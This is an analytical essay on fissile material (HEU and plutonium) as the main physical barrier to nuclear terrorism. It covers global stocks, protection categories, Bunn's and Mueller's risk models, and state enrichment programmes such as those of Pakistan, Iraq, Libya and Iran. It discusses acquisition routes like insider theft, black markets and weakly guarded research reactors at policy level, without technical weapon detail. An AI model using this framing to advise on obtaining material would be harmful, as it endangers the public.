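# Fissile material as the main physical barrier to nuclear terrorism

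## Fissile material, who holds it, and what counts as nuclear terrorism

Fissile material is material that can sustain the fast chain reaction of a nuclear explosion, in practice highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. Every nuclear weapon contains at least one of the two. Most scholars of nuclear terrorism think that a group without government backing would find this material much harder to get than knowledge of how weapons work, and that this is the main reason no such group has set off a nuclear explosion. AI developers have recently taken an interest in this argument because it bears on how much an AI system could help a would-be nuclear terrorist. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025), which grew out of meetings between the AI industry and nuclear security experts, reports that experts generally see access to nuclear material as the main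 bottleneck.

Fissile material is the main physical barrier to nuclear terrorism, even though governments hold about 1,800 tonnes of it. The physics of nuclear explosives has been public for decades. In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science, wrote that a small group could possibly design a crude nuclear explosive if somebody supplied enough fissile material. *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), a chapter in a National Academies study of US strategy, repeats that judgement and adds that open information on the subject is plentiful, though some of it is suspect.

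No group is publicly known to have obtained enough fissile material for a bomb. In a 2010 policy brief, Harvard's Belfer Center said it knew of no case in which terrorists had acquired any fissile material. In 2024, the National Academies reviewed the fifteen years since a US commission on weapons of mass destruction had reported, and found no known case of terrorists acquiring a nuclear weapon or a home-made nuclear device. Intelligence services may know of cases they have not disclosed.

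### Why neither material comes out of a mine

Natural uranium cannot produce a nuclear explosion. It is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. Almost all of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and only about 0.7% is uranium-235, which can. Enrichment is the industrial process that raises the share of uranium-235. Because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, enrichment plants separate them using their small difference in weight, and nearly all plants now use gas centrifuges.

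Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to no more than 5% uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU). The US Code (2017) uses this threshold, as do most national rules on guarding nuclear material and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civil nuclear programmes. The threshold is a convention, and physicists have begun to dispute it for high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), a reactor fuel enriched to between 5% and just under 20%. According to an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, most of the world's HEU is 90–93% uranium-235.

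Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors make it as a by-product when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and some of it turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with waste products so radioactive that the fuel is dangerous to approach. A second industrial process, reprocessing, dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. Once separated, the plutonium is easier to steal because the fuel's intense radiation no longer protects it. Plutonium from power reactors differs in isotopic composition from the plutonium made for weapon programmes, but specialists regard most mixtures as usable in weapons, so serious counts of fissile material include civil stocks.

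Few countries enrich uranium or separate plutonium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Fissile material stocks*, a running tally by an independent group of arms-control and nonproliferation experts, lists fourteen countries with enrichment plants and five that separate plutonium from power-reactor fuel: France, Russia, Japan, India and China. Not all fourteen have working enrichment plants. Japan's was not operating in 2025, Argentina shows no sign of production, and the state of Iran's plants has been uncertain since Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025 and again in early 2026. According to the National Academies' *The Risks Associated with Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* (2024), building and running such facilities is beyond the capability of non-state groups.

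### The official categories

Rules on guarding nuclear material sort it by type and quantity. The standard table comes from the IAEA guidance document INFCIRC/225, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix M to Part 110* reproduces it in US regulations. Category I, which gets the strictest protection, begins at 2 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium, or at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to 20% or more. Smaller amounts fall into Categories II and III. Uranium enriched to less than 20% does not reach Category I in any quantity. Lackner and Kara describe Category I as the material that could lead most directly to an improvised nuclear weapon.

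These legal thresholds set how heavily a state should guard a given quantity of material, and are not estimates of how much a weapon needs. Under a footnote to the table, fuel that was in Category I or II before it went into a reactor may drop one category while it remains intensely radioactive. The regulators treat the radiation as a form of protection, which reprocessing removes.

The IAEA cannot enforce any of this. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, a paper on the website of Australia's foreign ministry, says that INFCIRC/225 has long been the accepted international standard but is not binding by itself. It becomes legally binding when two governments write it into a nuclear supply agreement. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is a treaty that binds its members, and one of its annexes sets the same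 Category I thresholds. The guidance is now due for revision, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026) describes this as one of two near-term chances for governments to raise the standard.

### Four different things called nuclear terrorism

The legal definition of nuclear terrorism is broad. Article 2 of the 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism (FCDO, 2014) makes it an offence to possess or use radioactive material, make a device, or damage a nuclear facility with intent to kill, seriously injure or do substantial damage. Someone who buries a hospital's radiation source in a park to hurt passers-by and a group that destroys a city centre with a uranium bomb would both be nuclear terrorists.

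The two face almost entirely different barriers. Charles Ferguson and William Potter made the usual division in *The Four Faces of Nuclear Terrorism* (2004). Its closing chapter, *Meeting the Challenge*, lists detonating a stolen weapon, building a crude weapon from stolen or purchased fissile material, sabotaging nuclear installations, and dispersing radioactive material. The National Academies kept essentially the same list twenty years later.

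Specialists call this crude weapon an improvised nuclear device. It would be less reliable than a military weapon, and its makers could not confidently predict its yield. The National Academies nevertheless estimate that one detonated in a major city could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. The group would need to obtain HEU or plutonium to build one.

A stolen military weapon would probably be far more destructive than an improvised device, with a yield of up to hundreds of kilotons, and would already contain its fissile material. The obstacles are therefore military custody of the world's roughly 12,200 warheads and the built-in controls meant to prevent unauthorised use. All US weapons have such controls, but little is public about how well those of other countries work. Thieves who could not use a stolen weapon might still want the material in it, but the National Academies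 consider insider help a more probable source of material for a group that wants to build its own device.

A dirty bomb, or radiological dispersal device, scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives or by some other means, without a nuclear explosion. The materials usually considered include caesium-137 and cobalt-60, which hospitals and industry use at many sites, often with modest security. They emit dangerous radiation but cannot sustain a chain reaction, so the scarcity of fissile material does not make a dirty bomb harder to build. In 1995 the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where to find a package of caesium-137 in a Moscow park, to show that the Chechens could carry out such an attack. A real attack would do mostly economic and psychological harm, but could also kill some people.

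Saboteurs of a reactor or fuel store do not need to obtain radioactive material, because it is already on the site. The barriers are the plant's security and the engineering of its safety systems. Insiders have sabotaged nuclear plants, though rarely. In August 2014, the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium shut down automatically after an act of sabotage, and the culprits remain unidentified.

The fissile material barrier that scholars describe applies only to the improvised nuclear device. Confusing this device with other forms of nuclear terrorism leads to bad inferences. A theft of caesium from a clinic is no evidence that HEU is easy to steal, and guarding HEU well does nothing to prevent a dirty bomb.

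The fact that no terrorist has yet exploded a nuclear device does not by itself show that fissile material is the main barrier. The ingredients for a dirty bomb are much easier to obtain, and Ferguson and Potter wrote in *Meeting the Challenge* that terrorism with radioactive materials was "virtually inevitable". Yet the National Academies' finding of no known acquisitions in the fifteen years to 2024 covers dirty bombs too. Groups may have lacked the interest or the organisation, or may have found guns and ordinary explosives good enough.

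### Who holds it

At the beginning of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). Both figures leave out material still in irradiated fuel. The National Academies gave about 1,250 and 550 tonnes for 2022. The drop in HEU is much smaller than the estimate's margin of error, about 125 tonnes either way.

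Four of the panel's researchers, Friederike Frieß, Moritz Kütt, Zia Mian and Pavel Podvig, break the totals down by country in the appendix to Kristensen and Korda. They count some civil plutonium differently, so their plutonium total is 565 tonnes.

| Holder (tonnes, start of 2025) | HEU, total | HEU in or available for weapons | Plutonium, total | Plutonium in or available for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
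| Russia | 680 | 672 | 193 | 88 |
| United States | 476 | 361 | 87.8 | 38.4 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 22 | 120 | 3.2 |
| France | 29 | 25 | 105 | 6 |
| Japan | not listed separately | none | 44.4 | none |
| China | 14 | 14 | 3 | 2.9 |
| India | 6 | none | 12 | 0.7 |
| Pakistan | 6 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Iran | 0.3 | none | none listed | none listed |
| North Korea | uncertain | uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 |
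| Other states | over 4 | none | too little to list | none |
| World (rounded) | 1,240 | 1,100 | 565 | 140 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the HEU is in weapons or available for them, whereas three-quarters of the plutonium is not available for weapons, and most of that plutonium comes from civil reprocessing. Britain has 120 tonnes of plutonium, of which only about 3 are in its weapon programme. Japan has no nuclear weapons but owns 44.4 tonnes, of which 8.6 are in Japan and the rest is in France and Britain, which reprocessed Japanese fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) puts the total plutonium that governments declared as civilian at about 379 tonnes at the end of 2024.

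Some material classed as "not available for weapons" still has a military use. Of the 115 tonnes of HEU that the United States holds outside its weapon stock, nearly 85 are reserved as fuel for naval reactors. Other material is classed this way because a state has promised not to use it in weapons. Russia's 193 tonnes of plutonium include 25 that it removed from its weapon programme and pledged never to return, but in October 2025 it formally left the agreement that contained the pledge.

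Some of the figures are uncertain. The US and British figures for weapon material rest on official data, and most of those for civil plutonium rest on declarations to the IAEA, but nearly all the others are outside estimates. The estimate for Russian military HEU has an uncertainty of 120 tonnes either way, which is more than the HEU owned by all countries other than Russia and the United States combined. A 2014 analysis suggests that France's weapon stock is well under half the figure in the table. Iran's stock, enriched up to 60%, had grown from 275 to 409 kilograms by May 2025, and by March 2026 it was no longer under international safeguards.

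### Scarce to outsiders

If fissile material is hard for a terrorist group to get, scarcity cannot be the reason. The strictest legal category for plutonium begins at 2 kilograms, about four millionths of the world's plutonium.

Specialists call fissile material scarce because it is hard to obtain outside a small number of state-controlled programmes, whatever the total quantity. Russia and the United States hold 79% of the world's weapons-usable material, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative's count, and the National Academies find that only 22 countries have at least a kilogram. There is no open market, so a group that wants HEU has to make it, steal it, or get it from an insider.

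The strength of the barrier can therefore change while the stock stays the same. A tonne of HEU in a well-run military store and a tonne in a neglected research institute count equally in the table, but the second is much easier to steal. How well the stocks are guarded, and whether they are growing, matter at least as much as the totals.

The word "safeguards" causes similar confusion because it refers to inspections and accounts that check whether a government is diverting civil material to weapons, not to protection against theft. Preventing theft is the purpose of physical protection, which consists of the guards, barriers, sensors, accounting and staff vetting at each site. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* notes that physical protection is each state's sovereign responsibility, and that the IAEA has no legal authority over how a state does it, though it will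 help when asked. Almost none of the world's HEU, and less than half of the plutonium outside weapon programmes, is under international safeguards, but these figures don't measure how well the material is protected against theft. An American warhead store is heavily guarded even though it is outside safeguards, and a civil laboratory can pass every safeguards inspection with poor physical protection.

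## The argument that material is the binding constraint

Because outsiders can get fissile material only from the states that hold it, many specialists conclude that those states can prevent a terrorist nuclear explosion by guarding it well. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security scholar at Harvard, made the case in Issues in Science and Technology's *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11*, as George W. Bush began his second term. Terrorist groups would find HEU and plutonium too hard to produce, he wrote, so governments that secured their stocks effectively could reliably prevent nuclear terrorism. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

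1. A nuclear explosion requires fissile material.
2. A group without a state behind it cannot make that material.
3. A capable group that somehow got the material might be able to build a crude device.
4. Therefore, keeping the material away from such groups prevents the attack.

Nobody in the debate disputes that a nuclear weapon physically requires fissile material. The other steps in the argument need different kinds of evidence, and some of that evidence is much better than the rest.

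Whether a group could make its own material depends on how big the job is and whether anyone has ever done it on a small scale. Bunn usually begins with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In the Belfer Center's *All Stocks of Weapons-Usable Nuclear Materials Worldwide Must be Protected*, he and the retired Russian general Evgeniy Maslin write that producing HEU and plutonium took more than 90% of the project's effort. He gave Canadian parliamentarians the same figure for both the work and the money, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Most of the money paid for enormous plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, cost much less.

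The 90% share is good evidence that making material is hard, even though the project had to invent its production methods and tried several at once in a hurry. CSBA's *Nuclear Terrorism*, a study by a Washington defence think tank, adds that the same step stopped Libya and Iraq, which had the money and territory of a state. But the share doesn't show how hard it is to steal existing material, or that the rest of the job is easy. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, so the
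 remaining tenth was still about $200 million, and some of the best physicists alive worked on it. Much of what they had to discover is now in textbooks, which helps a later group.

The claim that a capable group might build a crude device depends on expert judgement, because no group is publicly known to have had enough material to try. The most often quoted judgement is the Office of Technology Assessment's 1977 view that a small group could possibly do it. Bunn and Maslin add that, even before the discoveries in Afghanistan about al-Qaeda's nuclear interests, US intelligence had reached a similar view of that group, if it could get fissile material. Bunn told the Canadians that government studies in several other countries had agreed, but he was describing a crude, unsafe weapon built by a well-organised group that could stay focused on the project for a long time. Some weapons physicists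 think even this overestimates what such a group could do.

If a group needs fissile material and cannot make it, denying it the material prevents the attack whether or not the group could have built a device, so the conclusion holds even if those physicists are right. The claim that a group might be able to build a device matters because it gives a reason to guard the material. If no group could ever build one, guards at a uranium store would be protecting against an attack that could not happen anyway. Calling material the *main* barrier requires the stronger claim that a group with the material would be a good deal more likely to succeed at building a device than a group without it would be to succeed at getting the material.

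Denying terrorists fissile material also has to be nearly complete to prevent nuclear terrorism. A group needs only one source, and thieves will tend to choose the weakest site. Governments would have to worry about material stolen years ago and about a state giving some away.

### From international control to theft

The first people to reason this way were worried mainly about governments, not terrorists. In March 1946, a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, wrote a plan for controlling atomic energy for a committee chaired by Dean Acheson of the State Department. The plan, which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, started from the premise that nobody could make atomic explosives without uranium. The board doubted that inspectors could catch cheats if each nation ran its own plants, so it proposed that an international authority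 control the uranium supply and run the plants that turned it into explosive material.

In the same year, senators asked Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos and sat on Lilienthal's board, whether three or four men could smuggle parts of a bomb into New York and blow up the city. He replied that of course they could, according to the Belfer Center's *80th Anniversary of the Trinity Test*. Asked what instrument he would use to find a bomb hidden in a city, he suggested a screwdriver, to open every crate and suitcase. If officials cannot reliably find a bomb on its way to the target, they have to stop the plot earlier, and the material is the earliest physical thing they can control.

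John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University and the best-known sceptic about nuclear terrorism, considers Oppenheimer's answer an early exaggeration. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he points out that the blast of a Hiroshima-sized bomb would destroy about 1% of New York's area. This is a fair correction about damage, but it does not refute Oppenheimer's point about detection.

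Theft by private groups became the central worry in the 1970s. *Nuclear Theft: Risks and Safeguards* (1974), by the law professor Mason Willrich and the physicist Theodore Taylor, anticipated a nuclear industry that would move large amounts of plutonium fuel around the country. Taylor had designed bombs at Los Alamos and thought that a small group with stolen material could build a crude bomb using public information. He and Willrich wanted much stricter protection of the material. Mueller quotes Taylor calling the problem "immediate" and warning that in ten or fifteen years it would be too late, and notes that three decades later what Taylor feared had still not happened.

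Taylor's timetable was wrong, but the error alone does not make clear which part of his reasoning was at fault. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, thinks there may have been no group before the late 1980s that both wanted a nuclear explosive and had any chance of getting one. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, were only then taking shape. If he is right, the absence of nuclear terrorism before then does not show whether material was well guarded or whether a bomb was hard to build.

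After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the argument reached a much wider public. Bunn wrote about badly protected stocks in the former Soviet Union and at research reactors, and Ferguson and Potter urged governments to deal with HEU before plutonium. In *Nuclear Terrorism: The Ultimate Preventable Catastrophe* (2004), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison called nuclear terrorism preventable because no bomb could be made without fissile material. He also judged an attack in the following decade more likely than not. None occurred, but this is only mild evidence against his estimate, because an event with slightly better than even odds fails to happen nearly half the time.

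Allison returned to the odds in an article for NDU Press (2018), using the investor Warren Buffett's argument that a risk of 10% a year becomes a near certainty if it persists for fifty years. The arithmetic is right (the cumulative risk is 99.5%), but the conclusion depends on the assumed 10%.

In their writing from these years, Bunn and Allison say that material is the main obstacle between terrorists and a bomb, but also that much of it is badly guarded. Bunn wrote that some research reactors with HEU fuel had no more than a night watchman and a chain-link fence. If the material was that easy to steal, it is unclear in what sense it was the main barrier.

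### What "binding" means

A constraint is binding when it, and not some other limit, holds the result down. For a plot that a group has to carry out in stages, the idea has an exact form. Let N be the number of serious attempts in a decade. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt yields enough material, *b* the chance that a group with the material builds a device that works, and *d* the chance that a group with a working device delivers and detonates it. Then:

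expected attacks per decade = N × *a* × *b* × *d*

The probabilities are conditional. For instance, *b* covers only groups that already have the material, which may be unusually capable or well connected. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct even when the stages are related. The result is wrong if *b* is replaced with the chance that a typical terrorist group could build a bomb, since a typical group would never have obtained the material.

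Because no probability can be higher than 1, making a stage with a chance *p* of success easier can multiply the expected number of attacks by at most 1/*p*. That limit is two for a stage with a one-in-two chance and fifty for a stage with a one-in-fifty chance. The binding constraint is the stage with the smallest conditional probability, and it limits attacks far more than the other stages do when their probabilities are much larger.

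Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 2 attempts a decade, each with a 0.02 chance of getting the material, a 0.3 chance of then building a device and a 0.7 chance of then delivering it. The expected number of attacks is 2 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0084 a decade, or about one every 1,200 years.

| Invented case | Getting material | Building | Delivering | Expected attacks per decade | Multiple of starting case |
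|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0084 | 1 |
| Delivery always works | 0.02 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.012 | 1.4 |
| Building always works | 0.02 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.028 | 3.3 |
| Both always work | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.8 |
| Material ten times easier to get | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.084 | 10 |
| Material always obtainable | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 50 |

Under these assumptions, a team that never failed at building a bomb would raise the risk by a factor of at most 3.3. If the team also never failed at smuggling, the factor would be 4.8. A security lapse that made material ten times easier to get would raise the risk by twice that factor.

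If two of the numbers are swapped, so that a group has a 0.3 chance of getting the material and a 0.02 chance of building a device with it, the expected number of attacks is still 0.0084. But the conclusion reverses, because perfect skill would multiply that number by 50 and free access to material would multiply it by only 3.3. The four-step argument does not rule this case out, and doing so requires evidence about the sizes of *a* and *b*.

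The same product of three probabilities helps with the tension in Bunn and Allison. Making a stage easier can multiply the expected number of attacks by at most 1/*p*, so the possible increase is largest for the stage with the smallest probability. But halving any of the three probabilities halves the expected number of attacks, whichever is smallest. A government that wants to lower the risk therefore has no special reason to work on the binding stage, and should work wherever a given proportional cut costs least.

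Bunn's case for guarding material is mostly that it is the best place to intervene. He argues that the states holding the material know where it is, but once it leaves the building it could be anywhere. A secret workshop could be small and hard to notice, and he compares catching the material at the US border to defending a goal line thousands of kilometres long. All of this could be true even if material were fairly easy to steal, so it doesn't show that lack of material is what currently stops terrorists. That would have to be established to judge how much harm extra skill could do.

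The ceilings also assume that easing one stage does not affect the others, which is doubtful. Groups are more likely to attempt something they think they can finish. If perfect skill also doubled the number of attempts, the multiple in the invented example would be 6.7 rather than 3.3. Conversely, if material became easy to get, less skilled groups would obtain it and the average chance of building a device would fall. CSBA also points to a trade-off between how much material a group has and how difficult a device it would have to build, so skill and access are partly substitutes. The product is still correct in each case, but the numbers for more than one stage have to change.

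### Bunn's numbers

In a 2006 article, Bunn applied this kind of product to the whole world. For illustration, he assumed that two groups were capable of nuclear terrorism and that each had a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in any year, which gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year. In his model, each attempt follows one of four routes to a weapon or the material for one.

| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
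|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1 | | 0.20 |

By Bunn's estimates, an attempt has a 20% chance of yielding a weapon or enough material, and insider theft accounts for nearly half of that. Bunn gave a group a 40% chance of turning what it had into a working explosive and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 5.6%, or about one success in eighteen attempts. At 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of at least one successful attack is 3.4% in a year and 29% in ten years.

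Bunn called this one plausible set of values and invited readers who disagreed to insert their own. He counted three to six known efforts to acquire weapons or material over the previous fifteen years, or two to four a decade, but his example assumes six a decade to allow for undetected attempts. Using only the known rate, with everything else unchanged, lowers the ten-year figure to between 11% and 21%.

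Material is the binding constraint in Bunn's example, but not by much. The chance of obtaining it is 0.20, half the chance of building a bomb. Guaranteed access to material would multiply the success rate of an attempt by five and raise the ten-year probability from 29% to about 86%, while perfect building skill would multiply the rate by 2.5 and raise the probability to about 60%. A reader who accepts these numbers has good reason to worry about anything that makes building easier.

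Other specialists think material is harder to get than Bunn's model assumes. A writer on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) would have put Bunn's probability of an attack ten times lower, "given the evident difficulty of acquiring the fissile material". If that entire reduction came from the acquisition stage of the model, the probability at that stage would fall from 0.20 to 0.02, and material would be as tight a constraint as in the invented example above.

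The historical record is too short to show whether an attempt's chance of success is 0.20 or 0.02. Even at 0.20, three attempts would all fail about half the time and six would all fail about a quarter of the time, so the absence of any known success would be unsurprising at either figure. The years since the article appeared add little evidence, because Bunn's numbers give about a 50% chance of twenty years without an attack. There is no record for building a bomb, since nobody is known to have reached that stage.

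Bunn also used the model to compare two policies. In the first, better security halves the chance of theft by outsiders and insiders, cuts the chance of a black-market purchase by 40%, and discourages a fifth of attempts because they are less likely to succeed. The ten-year probability drops from 29% to 14%. In the second, counterterrorism removes a fifth of the groups and lowers the remaining groups' chance of success by 40%. This reduces the probability to about 15%, so the two policies have nearly the same effect. The article gives 9.4% for the second policy, which makes counterterrorism appear more effective, because it mistakenly applies the 40% cut to 0.034 instead of 0.056, the success rate per attempt.

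For simplicity, Bunn gave every group the same chances and treated each attempt as independent, so neither the group nor the police learn anything from a failure. Robert Downes and Christopher Hobbs of King's College London think this is a serious weakness. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (2017), they point out that engineers developed this kind of model for machinery, which doesn't adapt to new security measures as terrorists do. After airports introduced metal detectors, there were fewer hijackings, but groups turned to hostage-taking and assassination, with a similar loss of civilian lives. Bunn says that adversaries may respond to better security by improving their own capabilities, but his equations have no term for this.

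Downes and Hobbs also object to the model's inputs. To estimate how likely a group is to try the black market, an analyst must already understand the group's whole strategy, which the model ought to reveal. The evidence for Bunn's black-market figures also comes from only two groups, neither of which succeeded. Downes and Hobbs conclude that nobody can give a meaningful probability for nuclear terrorism, though they value Bunn's model as a way to organise the discussion and identify disagreements. On that view, 29% has little value as an estimate, and the comparison of 0.2 with 0.4 is useful mainly because it makes explicit a ranking that other writers leave vague.

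### Mueller's twenty barriers

Mueller uses the same arithmetic to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that a long series of steps can be wildly improbable as a whole even if each step is possible, and that people who warn of nuclear terrorism tend to take the obstacles one at a time and call overcoming each "not impossible". He lists twenty barriers on the route that most experts consider most likely, in which a group obtains stolen material and builds its own device. The plotters have to corrupt insiders who might betray them or sell them something useless. They have to move the material while the authorities are probably looking for it, recruit a skilled team without making families and police suspicious, and keep the work secret for months or longer. Then they have to smuggle the device to collaborators who know what to do with it.

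If the group has an even chance of getting past each of the twenty barriers, its odds of getting past all of them on any one attempt are one in 1,048,576. If the chance at each barrier is one in three, which Mueller considers somewhat more realistic, the odds are about one in 3.5 billion. More attempts would raise the total chance, but not by enough to matter, since a hundred attempts at one in a million still give only about one chance in 10,000.

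Mueller describes even odds at each barrier as heavily biased in the terrorists' favour. With twenty barriers that is debatable, because the result depends so much on how many barriers are counted. Splitting one barrier into two, each with even odds, halves the estimated chance of success even though the plot is the same. To get Bunn's figure of 0.056 with twenty barriers, the group needs about an 87% chance at each. People can reasonably disagree about whether 50% or 87% is closer to the truth for, say, keeping a workshop secret, and neither man has data.

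Using the same odds at every barrier also assumes that groups that clear one barrier are no more likely than others to clear the next, though groups differ in competence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one group in a hundred has a 90% chance at every barrier and the other ninety-nine have a 50% chance. The average chance at the first barrier is 50.4%, close to Mueller's assumption. But the chance that a randomly chosen group clears all twenty is about one in 820, more than a thousand times higher than one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the one competent group. Most of the others have failed by the tenth barrier, so the chance of clearing each barrier, given success at the earlier ones, should rise along the chain.

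Mueller also assumes that the group gets only one try at each barrier, but a buyer who meets a swindler can look for another seller. If the group had three independent tries at each barrier, with even odds on each try, its chance of clearing a given barrier would rise from 50% to 87.5%, and its chance of clearing all twenty would be about 7%, slightly above Bunn's figure. Allowing three tries at every barrier is too generous, since some failures end the plot. For example, a conspirator who approaches the wrong insider may go to prison. The realistic number of tries for most barriers is somewhere between one and several.

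Mueller's list is still useful because it separates tasks that Bunn covers with a single figure of 0.4 for building a bomb: finding a safe place, recruiting people, keeping them quiet and doing the technical work. Someone who sees those tasks listed separately may well want a lower number. Downes and Hobbs report that published estimates of the risk differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, with Mueller at one end and Allison at the other. A small part of the gap arises because Mueller's odds are per attempt and Allison's are per decade. At Bunn's rate of six attempts a decade, Mueller's lower odds still give a chance per decade about 300 million times smaller than an even chance.

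If each barrier in Mueller's chain has even odds of being overcome, no single barrier is binding, since removing any one only doubles the chance of success. If the barriers are grouped into stages, however, the stage with the most barriers is the binding one. With five barriers to getting material and ten to building, the chance of success is one in 32 for the first stage and about one in 1,000 for the second. Building would then be the binding constraint, but only because someone had divided that stage into more barriers.

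## Why non-state groups have not been able to make the material

Specialists, including Bunn and the National Academies, usually take only a sentence or two to dismiss the possibility that terrorists could make their own fissile material. Bunn's 2006 model does not include production as a route, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

The argument holds even if production has a small chance of success. If one attempt in ten went into production and 1% of those succeeded, the overall chance of getting material in Bunn's example would fall slightly, from 0.20 to 0.18, because those groups would have had a better chance with theft. Production matters much only if it is about as easy as theft. That could happen if better technology made production easier, or if better guards made theft harder and so gave groups more reason to consider production.

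### What production requires

Uranium ore is probably the easiest part to obtain. Many countries have it, and Aum Shinrikyo bought land in Australia partly to look for some. But a producer has to purify the ore and convert it into a form that an enrichment plant can use, which requires a separate chemical plant. A group that preferred plutonium would need a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

Governments restrict exports of the specialised equipment needed to make fissile material. The 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group keep common lists of items that need a licence, including some with ordinary industrial uses. A state can get round these controls with diplomats, front companies and its own factories, but a private group has fewer ways to do so, and each order it places gives a supplier or an intelligence service a chance to notice it.

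The plant also needs people who have done similar work before, because written instructions do not fully convey skill gained by practice, known as *tacit knowledge*. *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, an article on the CIA's website, gives the example of the cyclotron, an early machine for splitting atoms. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on how it worked, but scientists elsewhere often could not build one without help from one of his students. The cyclotron was at the limit of 1930s technology, so the example may exaggerate the difficulty of copying a mature technology.

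A production plant accumulates material gradually, so a group would have to run it steadily for a long time, whereas a theft can be over in a night. The group needs somewhere to work undisturbed throughout, and a breakdown, a defection or a police raid halfway through leaves it with too little material for a weapon.

Outsiders can follow the construction of a large enrichment plant from space. Zhang (2026), in *China to operate two more large enrichment plants*, used satellite images to date construction at two Chinese sites to within a month or two. Those plants are huge and commercial, and one meant for a few weapons could be far smaller. Iraq hid a very large programme from both the IAEA and Western intelligence until the 1991 Gulf War, but it did so on its own territory, where foreign police could not search. A terrorist group normally also has to hide from the government of the country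 it is in.

### Four state programmes as a yardstick

No non-state group is known to have run a serious production programme, so the best available evidence is the experience of states that have tried. Pakistan, Iraq, Libya and Iran are the most useful cases because they all started after the basic science was public and had help from abroad.

| State | Main period | Money | Foreign help | Material produced |
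|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1972 to first tests in 1998 | No reliable public total | Stolen European centrifuge technology, foreign suppliers | HEU by the mid-1980s, then weapons |
| Iraq | 1981 to 1991 | About $1 billion | Foreign suppliers | Tiny amounts of enriched uranium, no HEU |
| Libya | 1970s to 2003 | Roughly $100 million or more to one smuggling network | Centrifuge parts and a weapon design from that network | None |
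| Iran | Mid-1980s onwards | No reliable public total | Centrifuge designs and parts from the same network | HEU, but no known weapon |

Pakistan, the clear success, built its programme partly on technology stolen from Urenco, a European enrichment company, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* describes. A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Urenco subcontractor in the Netherlands, brought the designs home and later sold them to other countries. The designs must have saved years, but Pakistan still took about a decade to produce HEU, even with government funding and an army guarding the site.

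Iraq spent about as long and achieved almost nothing. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), the political scientist Jacques Hymans blames Saddam Hussein's management. Iraqi scientists began with enthusiasm after Israel bombed their country's unfinished reactor in 1981, but the leadership set them against each other and the programme came to depend on unreliable foreign suppliers. The IAEA concluded in 1997 that Iraq, if left alone, might have had a bomb made from its own material by 1994 at the earliest. Hymans thinks even that estimate was too optimistic about Iraq's progress.

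Iraq had not succeeded after ten years and a billion dollars, but scholars disagree about how close it came. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes using archives and interviews, differs with Hymans on this. According to a seminar report by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), she thinks Iraq could have succeeded during the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Hymans replies in effect that a Saddam who didn't invade Kuwait would have been a different ruler, so we can learn little from the comparison.

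Libya had the easiest start on paper, because it could buy centrifuge equipment from Khan's network. It paid the network about a hundred million dollars and never produced any HEU, although George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, later said that anyone with that much money could become a nuclear power. According to the VCDNP report, nearly every Libyan initiative stalled, mainly because the programme could not find enough qualified people, while officials believed that they were five years from a bomb. CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* describes Muammar Gaddafi's dismantling of much of the Libyan state as particularly damaging. Libya may be the most informative of the four cases for judging whether terrorists could make the material, because it had the equipment, money and territory, and lacked mainly trained staff and a working organisation.

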